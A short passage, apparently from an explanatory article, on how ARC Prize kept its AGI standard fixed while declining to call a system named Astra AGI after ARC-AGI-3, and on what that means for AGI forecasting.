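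Writing the standard down beforehand makes such disputes easier to settle. ARC Prize had stated at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, so it was not adding a requirement when it declined to call Astra AGI. Its definition of AGI has stayed the same while its tests change, and Chollet expects to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. This approach is consistent, but it gives forecasters little help with dates, because nobody knows how many more tests people can design that are easy for humans and hard for AI.
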